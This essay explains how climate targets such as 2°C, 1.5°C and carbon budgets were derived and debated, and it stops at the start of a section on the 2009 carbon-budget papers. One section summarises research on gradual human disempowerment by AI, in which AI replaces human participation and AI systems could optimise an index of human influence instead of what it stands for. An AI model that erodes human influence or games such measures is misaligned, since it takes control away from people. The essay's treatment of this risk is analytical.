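# Climate Targets and Integrated Assessment Models: Putting Numbers on a Global Goal, and Whether Human Disempowerment Could Have a Threshold

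## What it means to turn a global goal into a number

Climate targets are numbers that governments use to state how much global warming they will accept and how fast they will cut the greenhouse gases that cause it. The best known are the limits of 2°C and 1.5°C above the average temperature before industrialisation. Others include the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit, a price for each tonne of it, and yearly schedules for cutting emissions. The prices and schedules come largely from integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, energy and land use to the climate. Governments set the international targets under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty adopted in 1992 whose stated objective contains no number.

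That objective is in Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*. Countries' ultimate aim is the "stabilization of greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere" at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where anthropogenic means caused by people. They should reach that level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to stay out of danger, and for economic development to continue sustainably.

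So the negotiators picked a quantity that instruments can measure, the concentration of certain gases in the air, but did not set a level for it or define "dangerous". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments, called the condition about development a "double-edged sword" in its fourth assessment (IPCC, 2007), because both warming and expensive emission cuts can hurt development. In the volume on impacts, the IPCC found some guidance in Article 1, which defines the "adverse effects" of climate change as those with "significant deleterious effects" on ecosystems, economies or health. This helps only a little, because "significant" is also undefined.

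### Why "dangerous" stayed undefined

Oppenheimer and Petsonk, in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* (2005), reconstructed the drafting from the negotiating record and interviews with participants. When ministers met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in November 1989, the Dutch government proposed stabilising concentrations at levels that would keep climate change within "tolerable limits". Most delegations accepted this, but some wanted an assurance that economies would not suffer, and the conference added one. The Noordwijk Declaration contains the conditions about ecosystems, food and economic activity nearly word for word as they now stand in the treaty.

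The Austrian delegation introduced the phrase about dangerous interference a year later, in a passage on long-term objectives at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva. Austria had worked on the two treaties that protect the ozone layer, and its diplomats knew that neither had a measurable long-term objective for the atmosphere that would constrain later bargaining over interim targets. They wanted to avoid repeating what they saw as a mistake. In 1992 they got about half of what they wanted, a measurable quantity without a value. Austria's own 1991 draft had no figure either, although an expert advisory group had already proposed maximum rates and amounts of warming.

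Part of the explanation is diplomatic. *Global Climate Change Governance*, a history by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), credits "intentionally ambiguous wording" and the absence of binding emission targets with helping the convention win adoption and enter into force. The United States had insisted that even the near-term aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels be voluntary. Defining dangerous climate change with a number would have implied a limit on some countries' emissions, and governments seemed to understand this. According to Oppenheimer and Petsonk, when the subject came up again around 2002, developing countries and China objected to anything that might lead to caps on them, and the United States joined them in calling the discussion "premature".

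The negotiators also disagreed about whether to define danger in purely economic terms. One former US negotiator told Oppenheimer and Petsonk that the people who wanted such a definition "lost", because language requiring a calculation of costs was dropped from the binding text. The lawyer Daniel Bodansky read the same text as neutral on the point, so that a change people can adapt to might count as benign. The wording allows both readings, as the negotiators presumably intended.

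The decision fell to the Conference of the Parties, the yearly meeting where the member countries make decisions together. De Pryck, Viola and colleagues (2025), in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, describe it as one of the main places where governments both make and contest the world's response to climate change. The IPCC has stayed out of this decision. Chris Field, speaking for its working group on impacts, said that no purely scientific standard for danger exists. His *IPCC assessments and their possible use to assess the Long-term Climate Goal* (2013) lists what science cannot supply: the level of impact to avoid, the futures to consider, the probability to insist on, and the stakeholders who count. Even describing the evidence under the heading of Article 2 has proved sensitive. Three pages of a summary report alluded to the possibility that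 the world had already broken its commitment, and the IPCC deleted them in 2014, according to Climate Home News' *Watered down UN climate science report is still important*.

### From harm to national pledges

Without a definition, researchers and governments have worked backwards from a harm to avoid, to a temperature at which that harm becomes too likely, to a cumulative total of emissions that keeps warming below that temperature, to a yearly schedule that stays within the total, and finally to a pledge from each country. Oppenheimer and Petsonk's 2005 version used greenhouse gas concentrations where cumulative emissions are used today. Every step involves both measurement and choice, in very different proportions.

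Scientists can estimate what happens to reefs, harvests or ice sheets at each degree of warming, but they cannot say which of those losses makes the warming dangerous. In 2001 the IPCC grouped the possible harms into five "reasons for concern": threats to unique ecosystems, more extreme weather, net losses in particular regions, net losses for the world as a whole, and large abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The categories helped, but governments still had to decide which one should set the temperature limit.

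Two of Oppenheimer and Petsonk's examples show why this is hard. The disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet may be the gravest long-run danger and the slowest to reverse, but estimates of the warming around Antarctica needed to trigger it ranged from about 2°C to about 10°C above 1990, and estimates of when it might begin ranged from a century to millennia away. Mass bleaching of coral reefs was already happening, but the economic losses fall on tourism and fishing in a limited number of places and may never persuade every government. One might expect countries to agree most easily on either the largest and least reversible harms or the most certain and immediate ones, but few harms belong to both groups.

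The danger also varies by region, since a shutdown of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation might threaten Europe more than the United States. Unsurprisingly, the dangers surveyed in the published version of *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* pointed to limits anywhere from 1°C to 4°C. The chosen limit can also change even if the physics doesn't. The IPCC called the interpretation of Article 2 a dynamic process, because social values and political priorities change, as does scientific knowledge.

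**Temperature to cumulative emissions.** Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that warming depends mainly on the total ever emitted, and much less on when it was emitted. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, relied on this in its July 2025 advisory opinion, citing the IPCC for the point that cumulative greenhouse gas emissions are the primary source of climate risk. Researchers can therefore calculate the total emissions that correspond to a given temperature, with a margin of error. How to treat that margin is a value judgement. Field's slides present the choice as 50%, 67%, 95% or 99% confidence of avoiding a given impact, and the more confidence a government wants, the smaller the total it can allow.

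**Cumulative to yearly emissions.** A limit on total emissions doesn't determine how much is emitted each year. Suppose the world can emit 400 billion more tonnes and currently emits 40 billion a year. It could continue at that rate for ten years and then stop overnight, or it could start cutting at once and follow a straight line to zero over twenty years, since half of 40 times 20 is also 400. If it waits five years before cutting, it will have emitted 200 billion tonnes, and the straight line has to reach zero in ten years. In 1981 the White House Council on Environmental Quality made both points about fossil fuels, noting that a limitless number of schedules lead to any given carbon dioxide concentration and that faster use now means an earlier and steeper decline later.

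Some schedules fail on physical grounds, for instance because they warm the planet too quickly for ecosystems to keep up. Others are rejected because they look infeasible or too costly, a judgment that depends on which generation should pay and how much to trust technologies that hardly exist yet. Integrated assessment models are used heavily at this step.

**Yearly emissions to national pledges.** Dividing the yearly total among countries is a matter of fairness and bargaining. Physics contributes almost nothing to this last step, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever country emits it. The convention's principle is "common but differentiated responsibilities", which the International Court of Justice ties to each state's past and current emissions, its capabilities and its circumstances. Countries have never agreed on how to weigh these factors. According to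 IISD, they accepted in 1992 that rich countries should lead, but disagreed about whether the reason was historical guilt or greater means. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every country to submit a pledge every five years, but each country decides what its pledge contains. Nobody calculates the pledges from the global total, so they may not add up to it.

### Thresholds, limits and indicators

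A threshold is a point in the world at which a system's behaviour changes. A car taking a wet bend, for example, loses its grip at a particular speed, which depends on the tyres, the water and the camber of the road, and exists whether or not anyone has measured it. A limit is a line that people choose and agree not to cross, such as the speed on the sign before the bend. The road authority picked a round number for every driver, with some margin for worn tyres and poor judgement, and nothing happens to a car going one kilometre an hour over it. A limit can also be sensible where there is no threshold. Authorities post limits on straight residential streets, where no tyre is near slipping but the danger to pedestrians climbs with speed.

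For hunger, water shortage, malaria and coastal flooding, Oppenheimer and Petsonk found "no bright line" between undesirable and dangerous climate change, because the number of people at risk rises or falls gradually as the world warms. Reefs, ice sheets and ocean currents may have true thresholds, which governments could in principle use to decide where to set a limit. The convention's secretariat once suggested as much. UNFCCC's *Climate Change Information Sheet 19* compares the speed at which forests have migrated in the past, 4 to 200 kilometres in a century, with a projected poleward shift of climate zones of 150 to 550 kilometres. Many tree populations would fall behind, and governments might agree on what is dangerous for forests even if they cannot agree on what is dangerous for people.

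Scientists seldom know a threshold's position well enough to set a limit exactly there. One response is to set the limit at the lowest plausible value. Two studies that Oppenheimer and Petsonk cite did this and arrived at 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Because the threshold's true position is uncertain, that number partly reflects a choice about how cautious to be.

Everyday usage blurs the distinction. Skeptical Science's *Two degrees* has "speed limit" in its title, which is about right. IISD's *ICJ sets legal benchmark for climate action* (2025) refers to "the 1.5°C threshold" when reporting that the International Court of Justice regards 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal under the Paris Agreement. Yet by the same account the court also noted that warming of 1.5°C is not safe. The figure has its standing because governments agreed on it, and it would keep that standing if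 no physical system changed its behaviour there. (The opinion itself does not bind governments, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* points out.)

Global average temperature is also an indicator, a measured quantity that stands for something broader that can't be measured directly, in this case the harm from climate change. Local heat, rain and sea level do the damage, so Oppenheimer and Petsonk argued that temperature has less of an advantage over concentration than it seems to. Concentration also fluctuates less and gives earlier warning, because warming lags behind it. The IPCC listed sea level and ocean acidity as other possible indicators. Each would have shown a somewhat different set of harms.

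Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A school judged by its test scores will teach to the test, and the scores will then be a less reliable guide to what its pupils know. The problem arises when changing the measure is easier than changing what it is meant to track. Global temperature is fairly resistant to this, since no government can lower it by changing its accounts. But reflecting sunlight away from the Earth would lower the temperature while carbon dioxide continued to acidify the oceans. National emission figures are more vulnerable because governments compile their own.

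### The question from AI

Researchers have begun to ask for a similar number for human disempowerment, which has no established measure comparable to temperature. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without machines suddenly seizing power. People now influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because firms and governments need human workers, customers and taxpayers. As AI gradually replaces human participation, both kinds of influence weaken, and a loss in one system makes losses in the others more likely. For example, a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could become effectively irreversible. They propose metrics for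 tracking it, and their open research questions include where the "key thresholds or tipping points" lie, past which human influence is critically compromised.

The question of whether human disempowerment has a threshold may have no answer, or none that anyone finds in time. Governments agreed on a climate limit while the position of most climate thresholds was still in dispute, and they could tie that limit to emissions because a physical relationship connects the two. It is much less clear whether anything comparable connects human influence to a quantity that a government could cap. Goodhart's law would also be a bigger problem than it is for climate, because an index of human influence would be another measure for machine learning systems to optimise. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2019 warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning will increase our ability to "get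 what we can measure", and that this could itself bring on a slow catastrophe.

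## The temperature limit: where 2°C and 1.5°C came from

Accounts differ on where the 2°C limit came from. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, suggested the figure in the 1970s. The Stockholm Environment Institute describes its own 1990 report as the key source. The economist Richard Tol traced the limit to a German advisory council's work in 1995. In *2°C*, Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011) followed the figure through scientific papers and negotiating texts and concluded that it has no clear origin, because scientists and governments kept borrowing it from each other. The arguments for the limit are easier to trace, and they changed several times while the number hardly moved.

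### Nordhaus and the first advisory group

Nordhaus made the suggestion in a 1975 paper and repeated it in 1977 with a graph. Nobody had yet thought seriously about what level of carbon dioxide to aim for, and Nordhaus proposed, as a first approximation, keeping the climate within its normal long-term range. The world was already near the warm end of that range, so another 2°C or 3°C would make it warmer than at any time in the last several hundred thousand years. Nordhaus also believed that doubling carbon dioxide would cause roughly 2°C of warming, which linked the temperature limit to a carbon dioxide concentration.

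Nordhaus made the suggestion tentatively. Oppenheimer and Petsonk quote him calling the proposed standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and admitting that he was unsure even whether carbon dioxide should rise or fall. By 2010 he had forgotten making the suggestion, according to Jaeger and Jaeger's *Three views of two degrees* (2010).

Nordhaus cited no data for the natural range. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica later provided some, and according to the Jaegers they supported the claim that the world had hardly ever been much more than 2°C warmer than it was around 1800. But a climate could stay well within the natural range and still be disastrous for farmers, because that range also includes an ice-covered Europe, sea level changes of over 100 metres, and temperature swings in Greenland of up to 16°C within decades.

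The next argument came from biology. After a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, two UN agencies and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Its experts first proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, based on how forests and coastlines were likely to respond. They later examined more kinds of damage, including to coral reefs, and added a limit on total warming. Rijsberman and Swart (1990) edited the resulting report, *Targets and indicators of climatic change*, for the Stockholm Environment Institute. The contributors settled the targets and wrote the summary at a three-day workshop in Rotterdam.

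They called 2°C an upper limit, beyond which they expected the risk of grave damage to ecosystems to grow rapidly. They also warned, in a passage that Carbon Brief quotes, that warming beyond 1°C might already bring "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and extensive ecosystem damage. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) lists a "traffic light" system of managing climate risks among the target's roots. In those terms, 1°C would be amber, where serious trouble might begin, and 2°C would be red. Because the science was so uncertain, the workshop also advised reviewing and adjusting the targets periodically. Most later discussion dropped both this advice and the 1°C figure.

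### The German council's calculation

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the federal government, published a derivation of the limit for the first Conference of the Parties to the climate convention. Angela Merkel, then environment minister, chaired the conference in Berlin in 1995. According to the Jaegers, the reasoning came from the physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who later persuaded Merkel of the limit.

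Earlier studies started from assumptions about population and economic growth, then calculated emissions and the resulting warming. WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995) starts from the burdens that people and nature can tolerate and works back to the emissions that would stay within them. The council called this a thought experiment and based it on two principles, the preservation of Creation and the avoidance of unreasonable costs.

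The council derived the temperature limit from the first principle. It assumed that today's ecosystems could cope with any global average temperature that had occurred in recent geological history, but would change drastically outside that range.

| Quantity | Global average |
| --- | --- |
| Coldest period of the last ice age | 10.4°C |
| Warmest period of the interglacial before it | 16.1°C |
| Tolerable range, after adding 0.5°C at each end | 9.9°C to 16.6°C |
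| Temperature in 1995 | 15.3°C |
| Further warming allowed | 1.3°C |

The world had already warmed by about 0.7°C since pre-industrial times, and 0.7 plus 1.3 makes 2.0.

The margin makes up a quarter of that total. Pre-industrial temperature on these figures was 14.6°C, and the warmest period of the previous interglacial was 1.5°C above it, so without the added half degree the council would have arrived at a limit of 1.5°C. Engineers normally add a safety margin by staying well inside a known limit, but the council moved the limit outwards. It described this as a precaution in the main text, and explained in the appendix that it had drawn the acceptable range as generously as possible. Writing for the same council eight years later, Graßl, Kokott and colleagues (2003) gave another reason in *Climate Protection Strategies for the 21st Century*, that people and nature can now adapt better.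 None of these reasons explains why the margin is 0.5°C in particular.

The range itself also doesn't measure danger very well. It is good evidence of which climates present-day species and their ancestors have survived, but much weaker evidence of which climates eight billion people could live with. Under the table's limits, taken literally, a world half a degree colder than the last ice age would be tolerable if it cooled slowly enough.

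The second principle limited the speed of warming. Economists thought that climate costs of 3% to 5% of world output would seriously disrupt society, and the council took 5% as the most the world could bear. For comparison, it noted that western Germany was then transferring about 5% of national output to eastern Germany each year. Most published estimates put the annual cost of doubled carbon dioxide at only 1% to 2%. In the council's climate models, such a doubling corresponded to warming of about 0.2°C per decade. But the cost estimates left out droughts, floods and storms, as well as interactions with other environmental problems, so the council judged that warming of 0.2°C per decade could cost the full 5%.

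It then assumed that cost rises with the square of the speed, so that warming at 0.1°C per decade would cost a quarter as much, 1.25% of world output. In the last degree before the temperature limit it assumed that adapting becomes steadily harder. The permitted speed there is

0.2°C per decade × √(degrees left before the limit).

This comes to about 0.14°C per decade with half a degree left, 0.1°C with a quarter of a degree left, and zero at the limit. The council called its assumptions about damage an "educated guess".

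The 5% cap produced only the speed limit, not the 2°C limit. The speed limit has largely disappeared from political debate, perhaps because it was awkward from the start. Graßl and colleagues cited measurements showing the lower atmosphere warming at 0.22°C per decade, slightly above the limit, although the measurements covered only 24 years. They conceded that the speed limit had a weaker scientific basis than the temperature limit, and described the whole window as a normative setting, meaning a choice about what to tolerate. They also put warming so far at 0.6°C, give or take 0.2°C, which left 1.4°C to go. On paper, the world had more room in 2003 than in 1995, but these numbers are rounded and the second digit isn't reliable.

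### Governments adopt 2°C

The European Union's environment ministers adopted the limit in 1996, declaring that global average temperatures should not exceed 2°C above the pre-industrial level. They added that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 parts per million should guide efforts to cut emissions. That figure is close to double the pre-industrial concentration, and Nordhaus had also paired a doubling with 2°C.

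The recommended concentration soon fell, but the temperature limit stayed at 2°C. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the IPCC at the time put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. A concentration of 550 parts per million is consistent with 2°C only if the true value lies near the bottom of that range. When Graßl and colleagues included other greenhouse gases, they found that even 450 parts per million would keep warming to 2°C only if sensitivity was no higher than 2.0°C. They advised governments to aim lower still, which put the recommended concentration at least 100 parts per million below the earlier figure.

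In 2005 the ministers said they had acted in 1996 on the basis of the IPCC's second assessment. The IPCC did not recommend 2°C in that assessment or anywhere else. Cointe and colleagues note that it cites the figure as an EU proposal, so the references lead back to the ministers. The IPCC's 2001 *Working Group III* volume uses the German council's window as a worked example of a method, with the extra assumption that cutting emissions by more than 4% a year would be too painful.

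At a 2008 summit of the G8 group of large industrial economies, US diplomats reportedly removed mentions of 2°C from a draft that Merkel, by then chancellor, had proposed. A year later the G8 leaders, now including Barack Obama, recognised "the scientific view" that warming should not exceed 2°C. The Copenhagen Accord used the same phrase that December, but it was not legally binding, and the conference only took note of it. Governments formally adopted the goal of holding warming below 2°C in Cancún in 2010.

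Before Copenhagen, negotiators had discussed a set of linked numbers, including a concentration of greenhouse gases. They could agree only on the temperature, which Cointe and colleagues describe as the most readable option but also the vaguest and least directly binding. This probably helps explain its success. Negotiators can agree on a temperature and leave others to translate it into emissions cuts, whereas a global emissions target for a particular year raises the question of who will make those cuts.

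### Reading danger off several scales

Nordhaus and the German council had both judged danger by a single measure, the Earth's past temperature. In 2001 the IPCC introduced five "reasons for concern," which let governments consider several kinds of harm without first adding them up.

The IPCC presents these five kinds of harm, from threatened ecosystems to the collapse of an ice sheet, as columns in a chart next to a temperature scale. Each column's colour deepens towards the top as the additional risk rises from undetectable to moderate, high and very high. IPCC experts judge from the published research where the colours change. A government can then choose the column it cares about and the risk it will accept, and read off a temperature.

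The chart has five columns because different risks become high at different temperatures. In the IPCC's 2014 version, the risk from extreme weather became high at about 1.6°C above pre-industrial levels, while the risk of large losses for the world as a whole became high only at about 3.6°C. A finance ministry interested in world output and a government whose coast depends on a reef could both read the chart correctly and choose limits 2°C apart. These temperatures also change as research advances. By 2018 the IPCC had lowered the temperature at which the risk of large abrupt changes becomes high from around 4°C to 2.5°C, largely because of new work on the West Antarctic ice sheet.

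Graßl and colleagues tried something similar in 2003. They took the three conditions in Article 2, on ecosystems, food and economic development, and further criteria, including the IPCC's reasons for concern, and looked for a temperature at which the impacts under each became intolerable. They estimated a limit of about 2°C for ecosystems. They also put the limit for food at about 2°C, because above that they expected worldwide losses in farm production and a steep rise in the number of people short of water. They found no threshold for health because the data were too poor, and the estimates for ice sheets and ocean currents were too uncertain to use. They admitted that science could not yet derive a limit rigorously from impacts and that their own assessment was qualitative. Their assessment gives 2°C some independent support, but the council had already been defending the figure for eight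 years and was unlikely to approach the evidence without preconceptions.

Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, had the more basic reservation that a global chart shows the risks poorly because they are local and differ by sector. When global average warming reaches 2°C, some land areas will have warmed by as much as 5°C. Governments that set the limit by the average risk accept that about half of humanity will face more danger than that. The world has probably already passed any limit that would protect everyone.

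### How 1.5°C became the leading goal

In 1995 the German council noted that average costs of 5% of world output would mean far heavier losses for some countries. It mentioned Bangladesh and the island states in passing as examples, and they later forced the revision of the limit.

The Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group of low-lying and coastal countries, argued that 2°C of warming would threaten the existence of some of its members. Some research already supported a lower limit. The Jaegers cite a 2001 study by Martin Parry and colleagues, *Millions at Risk*, in which the number of people facing water shortage rose so steeply with temperature that a limit of 1.5°C seemed justified. Tol objected that the study ignored people's capacity to respond to shortages.

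At Copenhagen the islands and many of the poorest countries pressed for 1.5°C and got a promise that governments would consider it by 2015. At Cancún governments turned this promise into a formal review. Its main part was a structured expert dialogue, a series of meetings between 2013 and 2015 in which delegates questioned scientists. The dialogue's report rejected the idea that warming up to 2°C was safe. In a passage that Knutti and colleagues quote, it recommended treating 2°C as an upper limit, "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", and preferring less warming. According to Deceleration's *In-depth IPCC's 1.5 degree report on climate change*, the dialogue found the science on 1.5°C less robust but still recommended pushing the defence line as low as possible.

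By 2015 more than a hundred countries supported the 1.5°C limit that the islands had sought. The Paris Agreement that December committed governments to holding warming "well below" 2°C and, in weaker wording, to pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

Governments then asked the IPCC to report on what 1.5°C would involve, so, as with 2°C, the goal came before the full assessment. Its 2018 special report found that the extra half degree mattered more than many people had assumed. Coral reefs would decline by a further 70% to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. Sea level in 2100 would be about ten centimetres lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, exposing up to ten million fewer people to the risks. The Arctic Ocean would be free of sea ice in summer about once a century at 1.5°C and at least once a decade at 2°C.

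These findings changed the politics, though not immediately. At the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. In Glasgow in 2021, governments recognised that the impacts would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and resolved to pursue further efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C.

That resolution became important in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The court held that 1.5°C is the primary temperature goal the parties have agreed on, although the wording of the Paris Agreement suggests that 2°C is the firm commitment and 1.5°C the aspiration. It relied on the parties' decisions since Paris, including the Glasgow one, which it treated as agreements on how to interpret the treaty. It also held that governments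 are not entirely free to set their own pledges, because together the pledges must be capable of achieving the 1.5°C goal.

### Does science show that 2°C is the danger line?

Politicians and journalists have often presented 2°C as a scientific finding, as the G8 did in 2009. Several things would have to be true for that description to be right.

Knutti and colleagues, writing shortly before the Paris conference, found that no scientific assessment had ever defended or recommended a particular target. The German council's calculation comes closest, but the council called it a normative setting. The IPCC describes the risks at different temperatures but has no mandate to tell governments which to choose.

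Something in the climate would also have to change at about 2°C. The Jaegers call this the catastrophe view. *Setting a long-term climate objective*, a paper from the British think tank IPPR, comes close to it. It presents 2°C as a ceiling from which temperature should fall again quickly, to preserve the Greenland ice sheet, whose melting would raise the sea by six to seven metres, and to avoid carbon-cycle feedbacks that could add another 3°C. Knutti and colleagues accept that some local systems have clear thresholds and that long-term sea level rise is likely to be much larger above 2°C because of Greenland. But they found little evidence of a single threshold for the planet as a whole, and if there is one, nobody knows where it is. Most large-scale physical changes, such as those in global rainfall, increase roughly in proportion to temperature up to about 4°C.

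The claim requires warming below the line to be reasonably safe, and this is its weakest part. The 1990 report warned of extensive damage beyond 1°C, and less than 1°C of warming had already affected most regions by the time Knutti and colleagues wrote.

Finally, science would have to be able to measure danger, but calling a loss dangerous is partly a value judgement. The Jaegers think people often separate facts from values too sharply, because many ordinary words describe and evaluate at once. A doctor who calls a patient's blood pressure dangerous is both reporting a risk of stroke and recommending treatment. That seems right, but it works because the doctor and patient both want to avoid strokes, and governments have much less agreement of that kind to rely on.

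The claim therefore fails as it stands. That doesn't make the limit arbitrary or unscientific, because people can use good evidence to choose a limit even where nature has no boundary. The risk of a car crash rises continuously with the alcohol in a driver's blood, and countries have set different legal limits, commonly 0.05% or 0.08%. No experiment could show that one of these is the true danger line, but both rest on evidence, and a limit of 0.3% would be indefensible.

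The climate evidence is similar. Knutti and colleagues cite research in which very hot days become about six times as frequent with 1°C of warming and more than twenty times as frequent with 2°C. There is no sudden jump, but each half degree does more harm than the last, which is a good reason to prefer a low limit. However, this evidence isn't enough to choose between 1.5°C, 1.8°C and 2°C. That choice depends on the cost of cutting emissions and on whose losses count.

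### Whether temperature is the right thing to limit

In a 2014 *Nature* article, the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel urged governments to abandon the 2°C goal, partly because surface temperature is a poor indicator of the stress on the climate. Surface temperature had risen little since 1998, even though the oceans had kept absorbing heat. They proposed tracking several "vital signs" instead, including ocean heat content and the concentration of carbon dioxide.

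Their reply to critics, *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), pointed out that trade policy has no single overall number, and that the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty by 2015, used many indicators. They wanted climate goals based on things that "real firms and governments can actually deliver". No government can control the global temperature on its own, so none is clearly at fault when it rises.

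Knutti and colleagues compared temperature with the main alternatives and still preferred it. Instruments measure greenhouse gas concentrations well, but impacts don't follow them closely, and temperatures would keep changing for decades after concentrations stopped rising. Ocean heat appeals to physicists because more than 90% of the extra energy ends up there, but the records are short, and deep-ocean warming has little to do with impacts on land. Sea level would keep rising for thousands of years after temperatures had stabilised. If the target combined several indicators, people would have a new argument about how to weigh them. Surface temperature has been recorded for more than a century, and it rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. Its relation to global impacts is complicated but undisputed.

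Knutti and colleagues have the better case on the choice of a single global indicator. The slow surface warming after 1998 is a problem for judging progress over ten or fifteen years, but much less of a problem for a goal that covers a century. Temperature doesn't capture ocean acidification or the speed of change, and its baseline is vague. The IPCC has used 1750 for "pre-industrial", but there is no instrumental record of global temperature before about 1850.

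Victor and Kennel's argument is stronger on what governments can deliver. Knutti and colleagues themselves conclude that the 2°C target has been useful for anchoring discussions but ineffective at producing the necessary emissions cuts. They recommended that governments agree on how to start cutting emissions and worry less about where to stop, because the next steps towards 1.5°C and 2°C are much the same. A government could follow that advice and still keep the temperature limit.

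### One number for many actors

The Jaegers defend 2°C as a focal point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the clock, though nothing makes the clock the best place to meet. On this view, 2°C doesn't have to be a natural boundary, and it hardly matters that Nordhaus's reasoning was casual or that the German council added half a degree for reasons that later changed. The number is good enough if it lets governments, companies and researchers plan for the same future, and a temporary overshoot is no cause for panic.

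There is some evidence that it has worked this way. AirClim (2025), an environmental group that campaigns for strict climate targets, says the 2°C limit influenced the targets or policies of governments including the European Union, Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. But it is hard to know what these governments would have done without the limit, and AirClim's aims give it an incentive to see an effect. Even if the limit did influence their pledges, it may have had less effect on their emissions, which are harder to change.

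The two friends both want to meet, so their problem is solved once each has thought of the clock. Countries are in a different position. Each one benefits from other countries' emission cuts whether or not it makes any itself, so agreeing on a number doesn't remove the temptation to leave the work to others. A catastrophic threshold at a precisely known temperature might remove it, because each country would then have its own reason to help keep the world below that temperature, provided it expected the others to do their part. But people who argue that 2°C is a focal point accept that nobody has found such a threshold there, so countries that agree to aim for the limit still need some other reason to do their share.

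The Jaegers expected governments to keep 2°C for several decades and perhaps redefine it in the light of experience. Governments added 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement, only five years after Cancún. For the next decade, a country could claim to be following the agreement while planning for either limit. Cointe and colleagues had seen that kind of flexibility as one of the strengths of a temperature target, since it allowed for both scientific and political uncertainty. It also let governments disagree about what they had promised, until the court gave 1.5°C priority in its 2025 opinion.

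## The carbon budget: from a temperature to a quantity of carbon dioxide

A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a stated chance of keeping warming below a stated level. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate a budget of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. They belong to a group of climate scientists who update the IPCC's main figures every year between its reports. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, so at that rate the budget would last a little over three years.

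### Why warming follows the total

Hausfather and Friedlingstein (2025), in *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025*, report that about 49% of the carbon dioxide people emitted over the past decade stayed in the air, while the oceans took up 29% and the land 21%. Only the carbon dioxide in the air traps heat, and there is no obvious reason for warming to rise in a straight line with emissions.

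Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, because the gas already blocks most of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million warms the planet about as much as going from 560 to 1,120, although the second step takes twice as much carbon dioxide. On its own, this would flatten the warming curve. But the oceans and land also absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows, partly because seawater that has already taken up a lot of carbon dioxide absorbs additional carbon dioxide less readily. More of each later tonne therefore stays in the air, and the two effects roughly cancel.

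Two effects also roughly cancel over time. After a tonne of carbon dioxide enters the air, the oceans keep warming slowly, which raises the surface temperature, but they also keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which lowers it. A tonne emitted in 1950 and a tonne emitted in 2010 therefore have about the same effect on today's temperature.

Climate scientists call the slope of this line the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. It is the warming caused by each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Young People's Burden* (2016) breaks it into parts:

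TCRE = warming from a doubling × share of emitted carbon still in the air ÷ carbon in the pre-industrial air

The warming in this formula is what a climate model produces after carbon dioxide in the air grows by 1% a year for 70 years, which doubles it. In the paper's simple model that is 1.89°C. The pre-industrial air held 590 billion tonnes of carbon, and a doubling adds the same amount again, so every 1,000 billion tonnes added to the air causes about 3.2°C. With constant emissions until 2100, slightly less than half of the emitted carbon stays in the air, which gives 1.54°C per 1,000 billion tonnes emitted. Budgets are measured in carbon dioxide, and each tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of it, so the result is about 0.42°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, close to the 0.45°C that Forster and colleagues use.

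In the same model, the line is not perfectly straight. When emissions fall by 6% a year, the slope drops from 1.54°C to 1.25°C, because the oceans and land have more time to absorb each tonne. The slope differs by about a fifth between two very different emissions paths.

Researchers can also estimate the slope from past warming, by separating the part due to carbon dioxide from the rest. The 2018 paper *The utility of the historical record for assessing the transient climate response* estimates it this way at 1.31°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, with a 5% to 95% range of 0.88°C to 2.60°C. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, and the evidence for the slope is much weaker than the evidence that the relationship is linear.

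### The papers of 2009

Before 2009, policy discussions mostly used concentrations, such as the 450 and 550 parts per million in the EU's early targets. To get from emissions to temperature, researchers had to estimate how much carbon dioxide would stay in the air and then how much warming it would cause, and both estimates were very uncertain. In 2009, three papers published in *Nature* within a few weeks of each other showed that warming could be estimated from emissions without calculating the concentration first.

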